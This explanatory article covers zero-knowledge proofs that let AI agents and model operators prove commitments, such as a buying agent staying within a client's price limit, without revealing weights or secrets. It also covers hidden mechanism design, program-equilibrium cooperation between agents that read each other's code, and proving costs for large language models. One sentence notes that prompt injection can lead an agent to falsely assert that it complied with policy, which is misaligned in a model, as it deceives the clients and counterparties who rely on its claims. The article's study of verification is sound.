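# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI model or policy satisfies a stated commitment

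## What is being proved, and to whom

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. ZKProof (2022), a standardisation effort run by cryptographers and companies, lists uses in its reference handbook such as proving that a person is an adult without showing her date of birth, or that a fund is solvent without listing what it owns. Since 2017 researchers have applied the method to machine learning, under the name zkML. There the secret is usually the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a neural network responds to an input. Companies that sell access to a model rarely want to publish its weights, but their customers and trading partners may want to check the companies' claims about it.

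Suppose a company (the operator) runs an AI agent that buys equipment for clients. A client asks it for a laboratory centrifuge and sets a limit of €10,000. The operator keeps the agent's weights secret, partly because they cost a great deal to train and partly because a seller who had them could test different wordings until he found the one that draws the highest offer. The operator publicly promises that the agent never pays above its client's limit. The agent now offers a seller €9,400. The promise matters to the client, and it also matters to the seller, because a client may try to disown a purchase that exceeded the agent's authority. But the seller must not learn the limit, or he will hold out for it.

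Without cryptography, the operator has two poor options: it can hand over the raw data, here the limit, or its agent can assert that the order is within policy. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes both as current practice between agents. Nobody can check the agent's assertion, and a model may produce a false one after a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the text an agent reads.

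### Statement, witness and the three guarantees

The prover, here the operator, makes the proof, and the verifier, here the seller or the client, checks it. The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret data that makes it true. A relation is a fixed mechanical test that takes the public and secret data and returns yes or no. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of an RSA key, where the public data is a large number N and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is N. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) uses the example of a welfare benefit for people who earn under $30,000. The threshold is public, the citizen's income is the witness, and the relation tests whether the income is below the threshold.

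A proof system must be complete, sound, and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. Soundness means a false statement passes only with negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Zero-knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives a small example that shows all three conditions. A number y is a square modulo m if the square of some whole number leaves remainder y when divided by m. Modulo 7, the number 2 is a square, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves remainder 2, but 3 is not. When m is very large and its factors are unknown, no fast way is known for an ordinary computer to tell squares from non-squares. A prover who can tell them apart wants to convince a verifier that a certain y is not a square.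 The verifier picks a random number z and secretly flips a coin. He sends the prover z² if the coin lands heads and z² × y if it lands tails, then asks which it was.

If y is not a square, neither is z² × y, so the prover answers correctly every time. If y is a square, both kinds of message are random squares and the prover can only guess. The probability of n correct guesses in a row is 2⁻ⁿ, so a cheating prover has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. This holds however powerful the prover's computer is, so the verifier only has to trust his own coin flips.

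The verifier hears only the results of coins he flipped himself. Goldwasser and colleagues used that observation to define a proof as zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced, alone and in reasonable time, a transcript that nobody can distinguish from the real one. The first version of the work, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), compared him to a reporter who need not telephone a police officer if he can type out the same conversation at home. The small protocol above meets this standard only if the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could skip the coin flip and send the number 42, and the answer would tell him whether 42 is a square, which he might not have been able to work out himself. The 1989 paper therefore gives a longer protocol that remains zero-knowledge even when the verifier cheats.

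A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but the statement itself is public. Once the operator proves that €9,400 is within the limit, the seller knows that the limit is at least €9,400. If he could demand the same proof for €9,500, then €9,600 and so on, he would learn the limit to within €100 when the operator could no longer provide one.

### Fixing the weights without showing them

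In policy documents, a "commitment" is a public promise about how a company or system will behave, but in cryptography it is a published value that fixes a piece of secret data. A weight commitment is a short value c that the operator computes from the weights θ and a random number r, written c = Com(θ, r). Lecture slides from TU Graz compare a cryptographic commitment to a locked box that one person hands over now and may unlock later.

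The commitment c must be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that opens it, so the operator cannot swap in another model and pass it off as the committed one. It must also be hiding, meaning that an adversary who picks two messages and receives a commitment to one of them can do no better than guess which one it was.

The random number r keeps the committed value hidden. If the operator committed to the client's limit with a hash alone, a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint, the seller could hash every whole number up to 100,000 and look for the match. Weights are much harder to guess than a price, but anyone who suspected that the agent ran on a freely downloadable model could confirm it by hashing that model.

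For small values such as prices, Gopalakrishna uses the Pedersen commitment, C = vG + rH, where v is the secret value and r is a random number. G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how many copies of G add up to H. For every possible v, some r gives the same C, so C hides v perfectly, even from someone with unlimited computing power. Binding rests on the assumption that it is infeasible to compute how many copies of G add up to H.

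With perfect hiding, for every value there is some r that opens C to it. The claim "C contains a value below 10,000" is therefore true of any C, and the verifier learns nothing from it. The prover needs to show that it *knows* such a value and the matching r. Cryptographers call a proof of this stronger claim a proof of knowledge. They define knowing by extraction, meaning that in an idealised setting one could recover the witness (here, the value and r) from any prover who succeeds. Claims about committed weights must likewise be read as "the operator knows weights that open c and pass the test".

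### One proof that anyone can check

The coin-flipping protocol convinces only the person who flips the coins. If the seller showed his transcript to the client, she would have no reason to believe it, since by the definition of zero knowledge he could have made it up. ZKProof notes that this deniability is desirable in some applications. But the buying agent needs a single proof that the seller, the client and perhaps a court months later can all check.

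A non-interactive proof makes this possible. It is a single message from the prover, and anyone can check it if the data needed for checking is public. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe the usual way to construct one, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. It starts from a protocol in which the verifier sends only random challenges, and it replaces each challenge with a hash of the exchange so far. The prover can then produce the proof alone, but a dishonest prover can also retry in private until a hash happens to be favorable. For a live exchange, ZKProof accepts that an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ may be low enough if someone notices repeated failures. For non-interactive proofs, it calls for a security level of about 128 bits, so that cheating would take on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts.

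*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) defines a proof as succinct if its size is constant, or grows only with a power of the logarithm of the witness's size, and checking it is significantly faster than running the computation. A proof with all these features is a zkSNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). It is called an "argument" because soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, and a prover with unlimited power might be able to cheat.

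### Four statements about one agent

An operator who announces a zero-knowledge proof about its buying agent could mean any of four things. In the table, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and r and s are the random numbers inside commitments.

| Kind of proof | Public data | Secret witness | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference: this output came from the committed weights | c, input x, output y | θ, r | c = Com(θ, r) and f_θ(x) = y |
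| Property proof: these weights have property P | c, P | θ, r, and sometimes a certificate | c = Com(θ, r) and θ has P |
| Proof of training: these weights were trained in way T | c, T, data commitment d | θ, r, dataset D, s | c = Com(θ, r), d = Com(D, s) and T applied to D gives θ |
| Rule proof: this action obeys rule R | action a, R, commitment k to private facts | private facts u, s | k = Com(u, s) and a obeys R given u |

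*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out relations for inference, for training, and for one common property, a model's score on a test set. Each relation includes the weight commitment, so a proof about a different model fails.

From a **proof of inference**, the seller learns that the €9,400 offer came from the published model, run on the stated input. Because that input includes the client's limit, the operator would publish a commitment to the limit and keep the limit itself in the witness. The client learns that the operator did not substitute a cheaper model, which is the fraud that worried Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) in *SafetyNets*. Neither learns whether the offer respects the limit. If the model tends to overspend, an honest run of it still yields a valid proof. *SafetyNets* says that its own system catches wrong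 computations but cannot catch a model's own mistakes.

A **property proof** concerns the weights themselves, before any deal. In the version Peng and colleagues describe, the test runs the committed model on a public dataset and checks that its score reaches a public threshold. The operator could use this to prove that the model stayed within the limit in each of 1,000 published practice negotiations, but the client was promised that the model would never exceed it. A property that covers every possible conversation is harder to state as a relation, because no test can try them all. The prover needs to include a certificate in the witness, which is mathematical evidence that proves the general claim and that the test can check quickly. The seller can read the same proof, but it helps him only if he also has a proof of inference for the same c, because otherwise nothing shows that those weights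 produced the offer he received.

A **proof of training** shows where a model's weights came from. The test in Peng and colleagues first checks the secret training data against its published commitments. It then runs the model on that data, measures the error and adjusts the weights until the error falls below a public threshold, and outputs a commitment to the result. If the client trusts an auditor who has inspected the dataset and found that it penalises overspending, she learns that this dataset and this procedure produced the model she is hiring, but not what the model will do in her negotiation. The proof is of little use to the seller, who cares about one offer.

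A **rule proof** does not involve the model's weights. For the centrifuge, the public data is the price, the order number and a commitment to the limit, signed by the client. The witness is the limit and the random number r used in the commitment. If the limit is 10,000, a Pedersen commitment to it is C = 10,000G + rH. The seller subtracts 9,400G, for the price, and gets 600G + rH, a commitment to the difference, without learning that the difference is 600. The operator then proves that the hidden number lies between 0 and, say, 2³². If the price were slightly above the limit, the difference would be a small negative number, which the group's arithmetic would turn into a huge positive one outside that range.

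This gives the seller what he wanted to know about this order. The client could compare the price with her limit herself once she saw the bill, so the proof is useful to her mainly before then, if the payment service refuses any payment without one. Neither of them learns anything about the next order, or whether the published model, another model or a person chose the price. Gopalakrishna built a similar system for a trading firm, but there the cap on a client's order is public and the amount is secret. That system also ties each proof to one order, one request and the two agents involved, so that a dishonest agent can't reuse an old proof for a new purchase. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) similarly defines authorisation as a relation that binds together an agent, a request, the circumstances and a policy.

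### From 1985 to AI agents

When Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, they contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener may ask questions. Their first zero-knowledge protocols covered only problems about squares like the one above. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, soon extended the idea to every statement in NP, the class of claims that a computer can check quickly once it has the right witness. Their theorem assumes that secure encryption exists. All four relations in the table belong to this class as long as the test runs in reasonable time, so zero-knowledge proofs about a model have been possible in principle since the 1980s. Researchers did not take up the separate problem of putting a neural network's computation into a form that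 a practical proof system can handle until three decades later.

Peng and colleagues date zkML from *SafetyNets*, which appeared in June 2017, although that system was not zero-knowledge. The client and the cloud server both knew the weights, and the interactive proof showed only that the server had run the network correctly. According to their survey, a system that let the owner of a secret decision tree prove its accuracy followed in October 2020, one for training in October 2021, and one for large language models in April 2024.

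Several proposals from 2026 attach proofs of rule compliance to the actions of AI agents. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) translates an agreed policy, written as a logical formula, into equations between polynomials. Before the agent acts, the agent or a prover associated with it must attach a proof that the equations hold. An international standard from the same year, ISO/IEC (2026), gives organisations guidelines on using zero-knowledge proofs to protect personal data.

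## Theorems on binding oneself to a hidden policy

The operator of the buying agent wants to bind itself to a policy and also keep that policy secret. Economists and cryptographers have shown that both are possible when one side sets a rule and the others respond to it, even though people usually trust a commitment because they can read the rule and compare it with what the party does. Secrecy is harder to achieve in the setting studied by a separate literature, which asks what two agents can achieve when each reads the other's code.

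### Three messages in place of a trusted lawyer

Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for the right to print one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) retell the story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* and show how to commit to a secret price without relying on a lawyer.

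Economists call a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome a mechanism. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. The designer chooses the mechanism, and each participant has private information, called her type, such as the most she would pay. A participant will want to know that she should not expect to end up worse off by taking part (individual rationality) and that she cannot gain by misreporting her type (incentive compatibility). Designers normally publish the mechanism so that she can check. But a published price can reveal a trade secret, since a buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand can infer the seller's costs by assuming the price was chosen to maximize profit.

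The protocol of Canetti and colleagues keeps the mechanism hidden and has three messages:

1. The designer publishes a cryptographic commitment to a description of the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism has the announced properties.
2. The participants report their types.
3. The designer announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed mechanism produces this outcome from these reports.

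The first message contains a property proof, and the third contains the equivalent of a proof of inference, with the mechanism in place of the neural network. Both sides also need a public random string that neither chose. The participants send only their reports, as they would if the mechanism were public, so the cryptography gives them no new ways to threaten one another.

### A secret price in small numbers

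Suppose a seller sets a secret price between 0 and 7. If the buyer's value is at least the price, they trade at that price. Otherwise the buyer should learn only that the price is above her value.

The seller commits to the price one binary digit at a time. All arithmetic is modulo 23, and a public random draw has picked two bases, here 2 and 3, from the squares modulo 23. For each digit, the seller picks a random exponent r from 1 to 10 and publishes 2ʳ if the digit is 0 or 3ʳ if it is 1. His price is 6, which is 110 in binary.

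| Digit | Secret exponent | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 3² = 9 |
| 0 | 7 | 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 |

The buyer learns nothing from seeing 12, 9 and 13, because each is the remainder of both a power of 2 and a power of 3. For instance, 12 is also the remainder of 2¹⁰.

If she now reports a value of 7, they trade. The seller reveals the price and the three exponents, and she recomputes the published numbers. He might now wish he had set the price at 7, or 111 in binary. To pretend that he did, he must present the last number, 13, as a power of 3. He can do so in this toy case, since 3⁵ also leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. But anyone who knows that 2⁷ and 3⁵ are equal modulo 23 can quickly work out which power of 2 equals 3 modulo 23 (it is the eighth). Finding that exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, and for suitable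 primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to solve it on an ordinary computer. With such primes, the seller can feasibly open each digit in only one way.

If she reports a value of 4 instead, the seller must prove that his price is at least 5, or 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 exactly when its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. So he proves that he knows an exponent that turns 3 into 12 and another that turns 3 into either 9 or 13, without revealing which. Cryptographers have had a procedure for such either-or proofs since 1994. The buyer learns that the price is 5, 6 or 7, just as she would have from an honest lawyer. In this version she must send the seller a random challenge during the proof, but the general protocol removes that step.

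A single price gives a buyer no reason to lie, so the first message needed no property proof in that case. Canetti and colleagues also consider a seller who charges one hidden price, s₁, for a 50% chance of getting the item and another, s₂, for the other 50%. The mechanism compares half of the buyer's reported value with each price. Suppose s₁ is 5 and s₂ is 2. A buyer who values the item at 8 gets nothing if she tells the truth, because 4 is less than 5. If she claims a value of 10, she gets the item for certain and pays 7, so she gains 1 by lying. This mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. The seller therefore proves at the start that s₁ ≤ s₂, and the buyer can safely report her true value without knowing either price.

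### The general theorem

To extend this to any mechanism, Canetti and colleagues set four requirements. They depend on B, a limit on how much computing an adversary can do, and ε, the largest acceptable chance that a guarantee fails. Let A be the description of a mechanism and M_A(t) its outcome when the participants report t.

A protocol is **implementing** if a designer who follows the instructions always passes the participants' checks, and the outcome is M_A(t).

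The **committing** requirement deals with designers who do not follow the instructions. For every strategy that a designer can carry out within the limit B, there must be some mechanism A with the announced properties, chosen independently of the reports, such that for every t

Pr[all checks pass and the announced outcome is not M_A(t)] ≤ ε.

If the designer's messages reliably pass the checks, he has in effect chosen one valid mechanism and kept to it, even if he never wrote A down.

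A protocol is **hiding** if nobody can tell which of two mechanisms the designer chose, provided both have the announced properties. More precisely, suppose a program that runs within the limit B sees a commitment and guesses whether the mechanism inside is A₁ or A₂. If it answers "A₁" with probability p₁ when the mechanism is A₁ and p₂ when it is A₂, then |p₁ − p₂| ≤ ε must hold for every such program. The same bound must hold after the third message, but only if both mechanisms give the same outcome for the reports. The outcome itself can still reveal a great deal. Canetti and colleagues mention one family of mechanisms in which a single outcome, together with the reports, reveals all the secret parameters.

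The fourth requirement is that the protocol be **computationally unobtrusive**. With a public mechanism, the work is proportional to the length of the mechanism's description and of the proof of its properties, plus its running time. The hidden version may multiply this by factors that grow only with powers of the logarithm of those quantities, and more slowly than any power of B or 1/ε. The requirement doesn't limit constant factors, which matter a great deal for a large neural network.

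The theorem is that a protocol meeting all four requirements exists, for any mechanism and any property that has a proof of reasonable length, if certain computational problems are hard. A program that broke the hiding or committing guarantee could be converted into one that solves such a problem. Any one of four assumptions is enough:

- the RSA assumption, which is closely related to the difficulty of factoring;
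- learning with errors, the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small random errors;
- the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a relative of the discrete logarithm problem, together with a binary version of learning with errors;
- a variant of Diffie–Hellman called bilinear.

Nobody has proved any of these problems hard. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards rests on a form of learning with errors, so the theorem would probably still apply if older systems were broken. The price example is more vulnerable, because a large quantum computer could compute discrete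 logarithms. A seller with one could change his price after hearing the buyer's value. But nobody could use it to recover old secret prices, because the published numbers fit every price equally well.

### Noticing a breach and punishing it

Under the committing requirement, a designer who breaks his promise will almost certainly be found out, but he can still break it. Canetti and colleagues write that a breach of a published mechanism is "publicly known and hence punishable", and they want the same to be true of a hidden one. They call such a commitment "self-policing". The term fits detection, but punishment has to come from outside the commitment.

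Suppose the buyer reports 7 and the seller no longer wants to sell for 6. The seller can send an invalid proof or stop replying. Either way, the buyer knows he has not kept his promise, and if he sent an invalid proof, she can show it to anyone. To get the item or compensation, she needs a court, a marketplace that expels cheats, or a deposit he forfeits. If he stays silent, she also needs a deadline that others recognise, because she has no invalid proof to show them.

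The payment service in the centrifuge example can block only excessive purchases made through it. An operator with a second bank account could pay from that account instead.

Canetti and colleagues name two other limits. If a regulator cares about the spirit of a law, which nobody can write as a formal statement, someone has to inspect the mechanism itself. And a proof that each of two hidden mechanisms is acceptable does not help a participant choose between them. Likewise, if two operators both prove that their buying agents respect the client's limit, she still doesn't know which agent bargains better.

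### Programs that read each other's code

In Canetti's protocol only the designer binds himself. When two agents deal with each other as equals, each may be willing to bind itself only if the other does. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, a game theorist, described a version in which each player either defects, which adds 1 to his own payoff, or cooperates, which adds 3 to the other player's. In the table, the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

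| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once and cannot make binding agreements, both defect and get 1, although both would prefer to get 3.

Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to play for him, and that each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative pair is two copies of a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Against this program, a player gets 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so the pair is an equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility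 of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the program back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

Here the punishment takes place within the game, because each program withholds cooperation from a player who has not bound himself. This works only if the other side has something valuable to withhold. It also supports many bargains besides the fair one. For example, two programs could require player 1 to cooperate 60% of the time and player 2 to cooperate always. Player 1 would then average 3.4 and player 2 would average 1.8, which player 2 would still accept because he would otherwise get 1.

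Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce identical code.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced comparing programs' text with searching for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

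Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. This holds even if the programs are written in different programming languages.

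The argument depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld explained to Filan that if two programs instead defect whenever they can prove that the other defects, the same reasoning shows that both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so gets a payoff of 3 when defecting would have earned it 4. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A search through all possible proofs may never end, but Andrew Critch showed that cooperation survives when each program checks only proofs up to some sufficient length. Oesterheld showed that FairBot also cooperates with a program of a different design, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*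 puts nine such programs into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with theorems for all 45 pairings. An automated system proved 40 of the theorems again without help.

These programs are a few lines long. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld doubted that one could prove anything about many of the programs used in practice.

### Why an agent might hide its code

Many agents have good reasons not to show their code to a counterpart. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms don't reveal how their bots work, because what one firm gains another usually loses.

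Threats give an agent a subtler reason to hide its policy. An agent known to refuse all threats will receive fewer of them, so refusing can benefit it even if someone occasionally carries a threat out. But few people would want their agent to refuse whatever the threat. If someone demands €100 and can credibly threaten to burn down a factory, the agent should pay. Threats that large take a lot of resources to make, so the agent will rarely face one. A sensible agent therefore gives in to threats above some threshold, but would like everyone to believe that it never gives in. An adversary who reads its code learns exactly how big a threat he needs.

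Suppose the agent's operator wants to convince a seller that the agent is trustworthy without showing him this threshold. One possible protocol uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it:

1. The operator encrypts the agent's code and sends it to the seller.
2. The seller runs a validator on the encrypted code. This is a program that outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it does not, and signs the answer with the seller's key. The result is still encrypted, so the seller cannot read it.
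3. The operator decrypts the result, checks that it contains only one bit and a signature, and sends it back.
4. The seller checks the signature. The operator could not have forged it, so the answer must have come from the validator.

The weakness is that the operator sees the answer but not what was tested. The seller could secretly replace his validator with a program that tests whether the agent gives in to a threat of €500,000, and the operator would decrypt the answer for him. With twenty such tests, each halving the remaining range, the seller could find the threshold at which the agent gives in among a million possible values.

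A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem because both sides agree on the question first. Canetti and colleagues use a version with three parts: a secret w, here the agent's code; a public statement φ about w; and a secret proof P that φ is true of w. The operator commits to w once and can then prove any number of statements about it. The operator makes the proof, so the seller cannot substitute another question. The soundness of the proof system prevents the operator from giving a false answer. As with the client's price limit, though, a series of proofs can reveal the threshold.

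One disadvantage of an agreed statement is that it is public, so the operator can build an agent that satisfies its wording and little else. The seller's validator could apply a private test, even a rough one, that the operator had no chance to prepare for. Another disadvantage is that the operator must have the proof P, while a validator can run the code on some examples.

The operator also cannot use a zero-knowledge proof to bluff. If the agent has a threshold, soundness prevents the operator from proving that the agent never gives in. The operator's silence may then reveal that a threshold exists. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a classic result called unravelling: under a range of conditions, once people can prove their private information, everyone behaves as if all of it were public. In the case of threats, operators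 whose agents never give in would prove it. Adversaries would then suspect that all the other agents have thresholds, so operators of agents with very high thresholds would prove that those thresholds exceed €1 million, and so on down. The result can fail when disclosure is costly, so expensive proofs might protect an agent's secrets better than cheap ones. It can also fail when nobody can be sure that the silent party was able to make a proof.

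### Disclosing a secret on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton study cases where keeping information secret causes harm. In their example, country 1 offers to divide a disputed territory with country 2 without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks the army is unlikely to be strong, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 rejects it and fights. Country 2 could let inspectors verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew the site, but it would not risk a guess, because it would lose more from a failed attack than it would gain from a successful one. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war even though both could have done better.

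DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices and then determines what to disclose and how to act. Country 2's device would reveal the country's secrets only to a device bound to accept a fair division and not to attack.

They prove that such devices can support, as an equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what the others could hold him to by punishing him. For player j with private information t_j, the condition is

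x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ₋ⱼ)],

where x_j is his payoff in the outcome, a_j is any action he might take instead, u_j is his payoff function and τ₋ⱼ is the punishment that the other players have chosen. The expectation is over the secrets of the others, who share them among themselves but not with the player they punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that no other outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Outcomes that waste nothing are included if they meet the condition. Without verifiable disclosure, some of these are out of reach, because players would lie about their secrets.

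The theorem needs strong assumptions. The players start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is. A player can withhold his secret but cannot misreport it. All players see a trustworthy random signal that lets them coordinate, and their devices can inspect one another and carry out the punishment.

The devices in the theorem identify one another by exact match, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version in which programs check each other's behaviour instead. To avoid simulating each other forever, these programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. A player who cheats can exploit this to gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of u.

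In the war example, country 2 could use a zero-knowledge proof more simply, to show that its army is strong without revealing the weak point. It would then no longer need to make disclosure conditional. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss cases where such partial disclosure is enough and others where it is not. But the proof would be about data that describes the army, so country 1 would still need someone it trusts to confirm that the data is accurate.

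### What real agents may lack

All of these results assume that one can state the policy and prove things about it. Canetti and colleagues consider the need for a proof a technicality, since a designer who knows that his mechanism has some property must have a reason that he could write down. That is plausible for an auction, but the developer of a neural network usually has only test results, which cannot cover every input.

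A second assumption is that the committed program is the one in control. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an obstacle to their own scheme, because an agent must somehow show that the code it shared governs its behaviour. In Canetti's protocol, the third message shows this for the announced outcome, because only an outcome that follows from the committed mechanism passes the check. An agent that sends emails, makes payments and signs contracts would need such a proof for every action that matters, but prototypes so far cover only a few kinds of action.

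Agents built by different companies must also understand each other's promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments like DiGiovanni and Clifton's require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical and may lead to incompatible implementations. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove much of the need to reveal code, but the agents would still need a shared format. Keeping both programs secret adds a complication, because FairBot needs a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot, and the other side must know what FairBot is to provide one. An agent with a hidden program would first have to prove that it belongs to a publicly described class, which the two companies would have to agree on beforehand.

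DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest another approach, in which copies of both agents read each other's full code inside a sealed computing environment. The copies report only what their conditional promises allow, and the environment deletes its contents if one of them tries to pass on anything else. Both sides have to trust that the environment is sealed. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and the power to bind themselves that their theorem requires.

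## Measurements of proving cost and model size

The theorem of Canetti and colleagues puts no limit on constant factors, and for a large neural network those factors determine whether a proof is practical. Most measurements so far are of proofs of inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters on a single GPU. Making a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model without one.

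### Why a proof costs more than the computation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It performs billions of multiplications to generate each token, arranged as matrix products with other steps, such as rounding, in between.

Matrix products are comparatively easy to check. Suppose a prover claims that AB = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector, say (2, 5), multiplies it by B to get (40, 54), and multiplies that by A to get (148, 336). C times (2, 5) is also (148, 336), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, C times (2, 5) would have been (148, 341), and the claim would have failed. For n-by-n matrices, standard multiplication takes n³ multiplications and this check takes 3n², which is over a thousand times fewer when n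 is 4,096.

In this simple form, the verifier has to read all three matrices, including the secret weights. Recent provers use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one value computed from each matrix. The prover then shows that the weight matrix's value agrees with the weight commitment.

Rounding and similar steps need a different method, called a lookup. A public table lists every allowed pair of input and output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that needs about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, or about 43 million per token, for a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. It must also commit to about 6 × 10¹¹ intermediate values, more than fit in the memory of the GPU or its host computer.

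The arithmetic is modular, as in the secret-price example, so a cheating prover could pass off one number as another that leaves the same remainder. Sable works modulo 2,130,706,433 because numbers below that fit in one machine word and are fast to multiply. Sums inside a language model can come close to that size, so the prover has to show that no quantity grew large enough to wrap around. Earlier systems used far larger moduli, which avoid the problem but slow every multiplication.

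GPUs normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A proof needs one exact answer, so the provers described here work with a surrogate model, a whole-number version of the network, and their proofs are about the surrogate.

### From small networks to language models

In January 2023, benchmarks of general-purpose proof systems still used multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network. zkLLM (2024) extended zero-knowledge proofs to language models, using sumcheck for matrix products and lookups for the other steps. It proved one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model in under fifteen minutes. Its proofs were short (under 200 kB) because it used an elliptic-curve commitment scheme, which a large quantum computer could break.

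*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, focuses on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Solberg puts its proving time at about 22 seconds on a CPU. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on one processor core, but notes that the preprint doesn't describe its experimental setup.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) set out in *DeepProve* to prove the entire path from input text to the choice of the next token. The public code supports GPT-2, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 2. The system proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 a minute when the work is distributed.

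The hashing in a Fiat–Shamir proof is hard to distribute because the prover must finish each round before starting the next. Solberg moved this hashing onto the GPU, so the GPU no longer has to wait for its host computer between rounds.

### The figures side by side

The table gives the main published measurements. For FlashProve, the single-request time follows from its measured speed of 17.41 tokens a second.

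| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | GPU | – | under 15 min | under 200 kB | – |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | – | about 22 s | – | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | – | 174 | 1 min | – | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | – | 86 | 1 min | – | – |
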